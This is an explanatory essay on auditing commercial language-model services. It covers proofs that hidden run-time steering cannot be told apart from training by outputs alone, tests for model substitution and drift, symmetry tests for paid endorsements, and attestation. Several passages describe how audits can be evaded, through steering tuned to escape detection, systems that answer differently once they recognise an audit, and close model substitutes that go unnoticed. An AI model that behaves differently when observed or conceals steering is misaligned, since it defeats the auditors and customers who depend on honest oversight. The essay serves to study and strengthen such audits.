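An assistant may give friendlier advice about a barking dog than its competitors do because the company trained the model that way, told it to be friendly in the system prompt, or added a run-time objective. Camargo proves that an auditor can't tell which from the answers alone, no matter how many the auditor collects.

### The attribution problem

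Let p0 be the base model's next-token distribution and Q the distribution that the company wants to serve. The proof needs only that Q gives no probability to tokens that p0 rules out, and a softmax rules out none. Give each token the score

score = log(Q(token) / p0(token)) / λ

and add λ × score to its logit. This multiplies p0(token) by Q(token)/p0(token), which leaves exactly Q(token). Now imagine a second company whose model produces Q without any steering. If the two systems match at every step, they give every possible answer with the same probability, and no test based on answers can tell them apart.

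Here is an example with two possible words and λ = 1:

| Next word | Model A | Score | Model A with steering | Model B without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complain | 0.7 | −0.56 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| talk | 0.3 | +0.69 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This is emulated fine-tuning in reverse: a base model plus a score can pass for a fine-tuned model.

The proof is about what is possible. Camargo reports no misconduct and says the paper doesn't establish that any major provider secretly steers its assistant for political or commercial reasons. The proof also allows any score, while a real scorer has to be practical to run and may leave traces, such as a delay before each token.

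Extra information can weaken the result. Some companies return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, along with the text. Camargo lists these as helpful, but I think that depends on whether the company records them before or after steering. Log-probabilities recorded after steering describe Q, which the auditor could have estimated from samples anyway. If they were recorded before steering, the auditor would see "talk" in 60% of answers with a reported probability of 0.3. No temperature setting could explain that, because temperature never changes which word is more likely.

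If the company claims to serve an open-weight model, an auditor can also run that model privately and compare the outputs. A difference would show that the company had changed something, but the change could be fine-tuning, steering or a hidden prompt.

### What an outsider can't see or switch off

Few companies provide much of this information. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked 11 providers in March 2025. Two returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, three for the top five, two for a single token, and four returned none. Several major providers had also removed or restricted a feature that let users adjust logits, after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full set of logits.

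Ordinary settings such as temperature also make comparison harder. Cai and colleagues point out that if a model scores slightly below its published benchmark results, the provider may have substituted a cheaper model or just set a higher temperature. Even with random sampling turned off, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts.

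The system can also change between one test and the next, so an audit done before a change is weak evidence of how the system behaves afterwards. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of xAI's assistant Grok. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

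The most serious obstacle for testing a run-time objective is that outsiders can't turn it off. They usually can't remove the company's system prompt either, so they have no way to check whether the prompt would have been enough. Suppose these are the shares of friendly answers from a hypothetical assistant:

| | No friendly prompt | Friendly prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 40% | 70% |
| Steering on | 65% | 72% |

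The prompt alone accounts for a rise from 40% to 70%, and steering adds only two more points. The company could still truthfully advertise a rise from 40% to 72%, and a customer who sees only the 72% can't tell how little steering contributed.

Then someone has to grade the answers. If the grader was trained on the same kind of comparisons as the objective, it will probably overrate the same answers, and over-optimisation will look like success. In the tests of Alignment-Aware Decoding, for example, the reward model seems to have shown a larger gain than people saw.

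Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give general reasons not to rely on outputs alone. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so they can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. They can also try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they can easily miss rare failures. And a company that knows the test can change its system's answers to that test without fixing the underlying problem.

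### Detecting a difference

Outsiders can still find out a good deal. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a commercial service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token, and average this count over pairs:

distance = agreement within the first set + agreement within the second set − 2 × agreement between the sets

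In the two-word example, two answers from unsteered model A agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two steered answers agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. An unsteered answer and a steered answer agree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The distance is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. For two identical systems it would be zero on average. To judge whether a measured distance could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

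With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had watermarked or compressed to lower numerical precision. Of these changes, the watermark is the closest to a run-time objective because it added 2.5 to the logits of an arbitrary set of tokens at each step. But that is strong steering, which makes those tokens about 12 times as likely relative to the rest.

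In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) across four Llama models. They found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity version's answers looked less varied, which might come from a lower temperature or a deeper change, but the distance doesn't show which.

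The test is weaker when a provider changes only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into those of the original, and when the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to roughly 5%, the rate expected by chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which checks how each answer from the service ranks among answers from a local copy. It uses ordinary-looking queries, so a provider can't easily recognise the audit and behave better during it.

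Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, argue that both tests struggle once an auditor allows for the many settings an honest provider might use. When they calibrated the two tests to tolerate such settings, neither detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Their own method runs in three steps:

1. Measure how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the claimed model, compared with that model's typical answers.
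2. Find the one temperature that best explains the whole batch, so that an honest change of settings doesn't raise an alarm.
3. Count the answers that remain very surprising, and flag the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

These are the detection rates when a provider of Qwen3.8-27B secretly answers 10% of 200 requests with something else:

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
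|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% on each of 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. These results are impressive for such a small sample, but the last row shows that a close relative of the claimed model can go unnoticed.

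*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official model's. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't prove that a service supplies the model it advertises, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Watching a closed model over time

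Tests that use a local copy of the model need its weights, which an outside auditor doesn't have for a closed model. The auditor can instead compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

Detecting changes to a model through its API is cheap if log-probabilities are available. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested a single token many times and compared its average log-probability with earlier measurements. They detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

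Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to do nearly as well with text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the logits makes one of the tied tokens far more likely than the other. If "talk" and "complain" have equal logits and the temperature is 0.001, adding 0.01 to the logit of "talk" makes it e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as "complain". To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tested. Their study covered 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods.

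Both methods can miss run-time objectives. An objective that was already active at the first measurement never shows up as a change, and random prompts may miss an objective that affects only certain topics.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, address the second gap by asking about the topic itself. They asked a model five general questions about religion or politics, converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and compared the average vector with an earlier one. They simulated ideological steering by changing the system prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was a Christian who believed the Bible was true. In the political test, they told it to sympathise with a conspiracy theory without saying so.

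For each topic, they tested 100 pairs of prompts on each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, leaving some pairs unchanged as controls. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. They also tested 50 pairs using Grok 4's real system prompt and one conservative Christian version of it, with 100% accuracy. Over all seven tests, the method caught 444 of 454 changes and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged pairs.

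This is good evidence that five questions can reveal a heavy-handed change to a prompt. A subtle run-time objective might be harder to detect, and the study didn't test one. Kröger and Barkett also don't report how many answers they collected per question, so the cost of a real audit is hard to estimate. Regular monitoring would also produce false alarms, about one a week for someone who tracked 20 topics weekly at the study's 5% significance level.

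### From detection to cause

They acknowledge that their method can also react to changes that don't matter. Earlier work with the same statistical test found that even typos in a system prompt can cause a detectable shift. An alarm therefore shows that the answers changed, but a person still has to read them to see whether the model's stance changed too.

Finding the cause is harder still. Mei and colleagues designed their test to catch substituted models, but it also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who didn't know about the prompt might have accused the provider of swapping the model. A run-time objective could be mistaken for a swapped model in the same way. Or the test could miss it, because the objective may shift every answer in a similar way and the second step partly removes such shifts.

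Camargo suggests symmetry tests to look for hidden advertising. An auditor asks an assistant to compare Brand A with Brand B, then reverses the order, and repeats both questions many times. If the answers favor A in both orders, even though the products are equally good, the result is suspicious. But the training data may have contained more praise of A, so the test identifies cases that deserve investigation without showing that anyone paid.

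Someone who can turn a system's guardrails on and off can test it much better. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) presents a University of Michigan method for measuring what each guardrail contributes. The guardrails are instructions in GPT-4o's system prompt. In one test, GPT-4o rated résumés as high or low quality with seven guardrails, which can be turned on and off in 2^7 = 128 combinations. Trying every combination on 4,870 résumés would have taken 623,360 queries, so the researchers collected 102,400 answers and trained a small network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings.

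They then estimated how often each guardrail should be on for the ratings to match those of human experts, where 0.5 means the guardrail makes no difference. A guardrail based on hiring research got 0.64, and a deliberately wrong one that stated the opposite got 0.36. Some guardrails that helped on their own were redundant when combined with others, which a test of the complete system would not have shown. Choosing guardrails this way raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, from 0.65 without guardrails to 0.71. In a second test, on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.66.

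The idea is sound, but the scoring only compares the overall share of high ratings with the experts' share, so a guardrail that gave the right number of high ratings to the wrong résumés would get a perfect score. The best result came from switching guardrails on at random for each résumé, which scored 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the best fixed combination. Random switching that ignores the résumé shouldn't do better on average than the best fixed combination, so some of this gain may be noise.

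The same on-and-off design would suit a run-time objective. Switching a system's prompt, objective and output filter on or off gives eight combinations. A company could test all eight directly, but an outside customer can usually test only one.

### Is it enough to judge behaviour?

A buyer might object that if the assistant gives good advice, it doesn't matter whether the training, the prompt or the steering produced it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box audits as useful because they show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Google went further in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code.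 Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

For many purchases, testing the outputs is enough. A shop choosing between two customer-service assistants can test both on its own questions and pick the better one. Knowing that one of them contains a run-time objective wouldn't help it choose.

The reply fails when the buyer needs to know about answers the test didn't cover. If 300 test answers are all acceptable, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad answers in a million. The system may also treat users differently. Camargo describes how a company could steer more strongly for people whose profiles suggest they are receptive, and an auditor using a new account might never see this.

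Sometimes it matters why a system gave an answer. An assistant could recommend Brand A in identical words because its reviews are good or because the brand paid, but US guidance on endorsements emphasises disclosure of such commercial relationships. The cause also matters when a company sells the steering, because a customer who pays extra for a run-time objective is entitled to know whether it does more than a free sentence in the prompt.

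### Secrecy and controlled access

Companies have good reasons to keep the details private. Competitors could copy an objective that took years of data to build. People who want harmful answers could study a published scorer and look for text whose harm it underrates. Revealing detailed probabilities is also risky, because researchers have used them to work out proprietary information about models.

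These are good arguments against publishing everything, but they don't justify keeping auditors out. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access while protecting a company's secrets. An auditor could run any analysis through a special interface without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Contracts could add legal penalties for leaks, as they do for auditors in other industries.

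Attestation is another way to check a claim without revealing the details. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software it is running. Camargo proposes that the statement include a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights, the steering policy, the sampling settings and the code. An auditor who had examined the system in confidence could later confirm that the company was still running the same system.

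Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second and the ordinary version 971, a loss of about 3%. The first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. Speed is therefore a smaller obstacle than the need for the provider to agree to take part and for the auditor to trust the hardware manufacturer.

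Attestation also can't show that an objective is fair or effective. It could prove that a company applied its declared "friendliness" score to every answer, even if that score rewarded flattery.

### A test protocol

A company that wants to support a claim about its run-time objective could let an independent auditor proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the system.** The company records the weights, prompts, scorer, steering strength, filters and sampling settings. Both sides agree in advance on what would count as success.
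2. **Write new prompts in matched pairs.** The two prompts in a pair differ in one respect, such as the order of two brands or the user's stated politics. Other prompts cover topics that the objective shouldn't affect. The auditor keeps all of them secret until the test, because a company could otherwise prepare for them.
3. **Turn steering on and off.** The auditor runs every prompt with and without steering, and with and without the best available instruction in the system prompt. Everything else stays the same. A fifth version shuffles the objective's scores among the tokens, which shows whether the scores matter or whether any disturbance would do.
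4. **Repeat the runs.** The number of answers depends on the size of the effect. To detect a rise in friendly answers from 50% to 60% with 80% reliability, the auditor needs about 390 independent answers per version. A rise to 55% takes about 1,600. Several answers to one prompt count for less than answers to different prompts, so adding prompts helps more than adding repeats.
5. **Use held-out graders.** People rate a sample of answers without knowing which version produced them. A model from another family can grade the rest, once the auditor has checked it against the people's ratings. The objective's own scorer takes no part.
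6. **Measure side effects.** The auditor also checks factual accuracy, refusals of harmless requests, fluency, delay and values that the company didn't intend to change.
7. **Check what customers get.** Through confidential access or attestation, the auditor confirms that the tested system is the one in service. Cheap monitoring with border inputs and questions on sensitive topics can then show when the test needs repeating.

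Without the company's help, an outside auditor can still write matched prompts, repeat the runs and use independent graders. But the results describe the whole served system on the dates of the test, so the auditor shouldn't attribute them to the objective.
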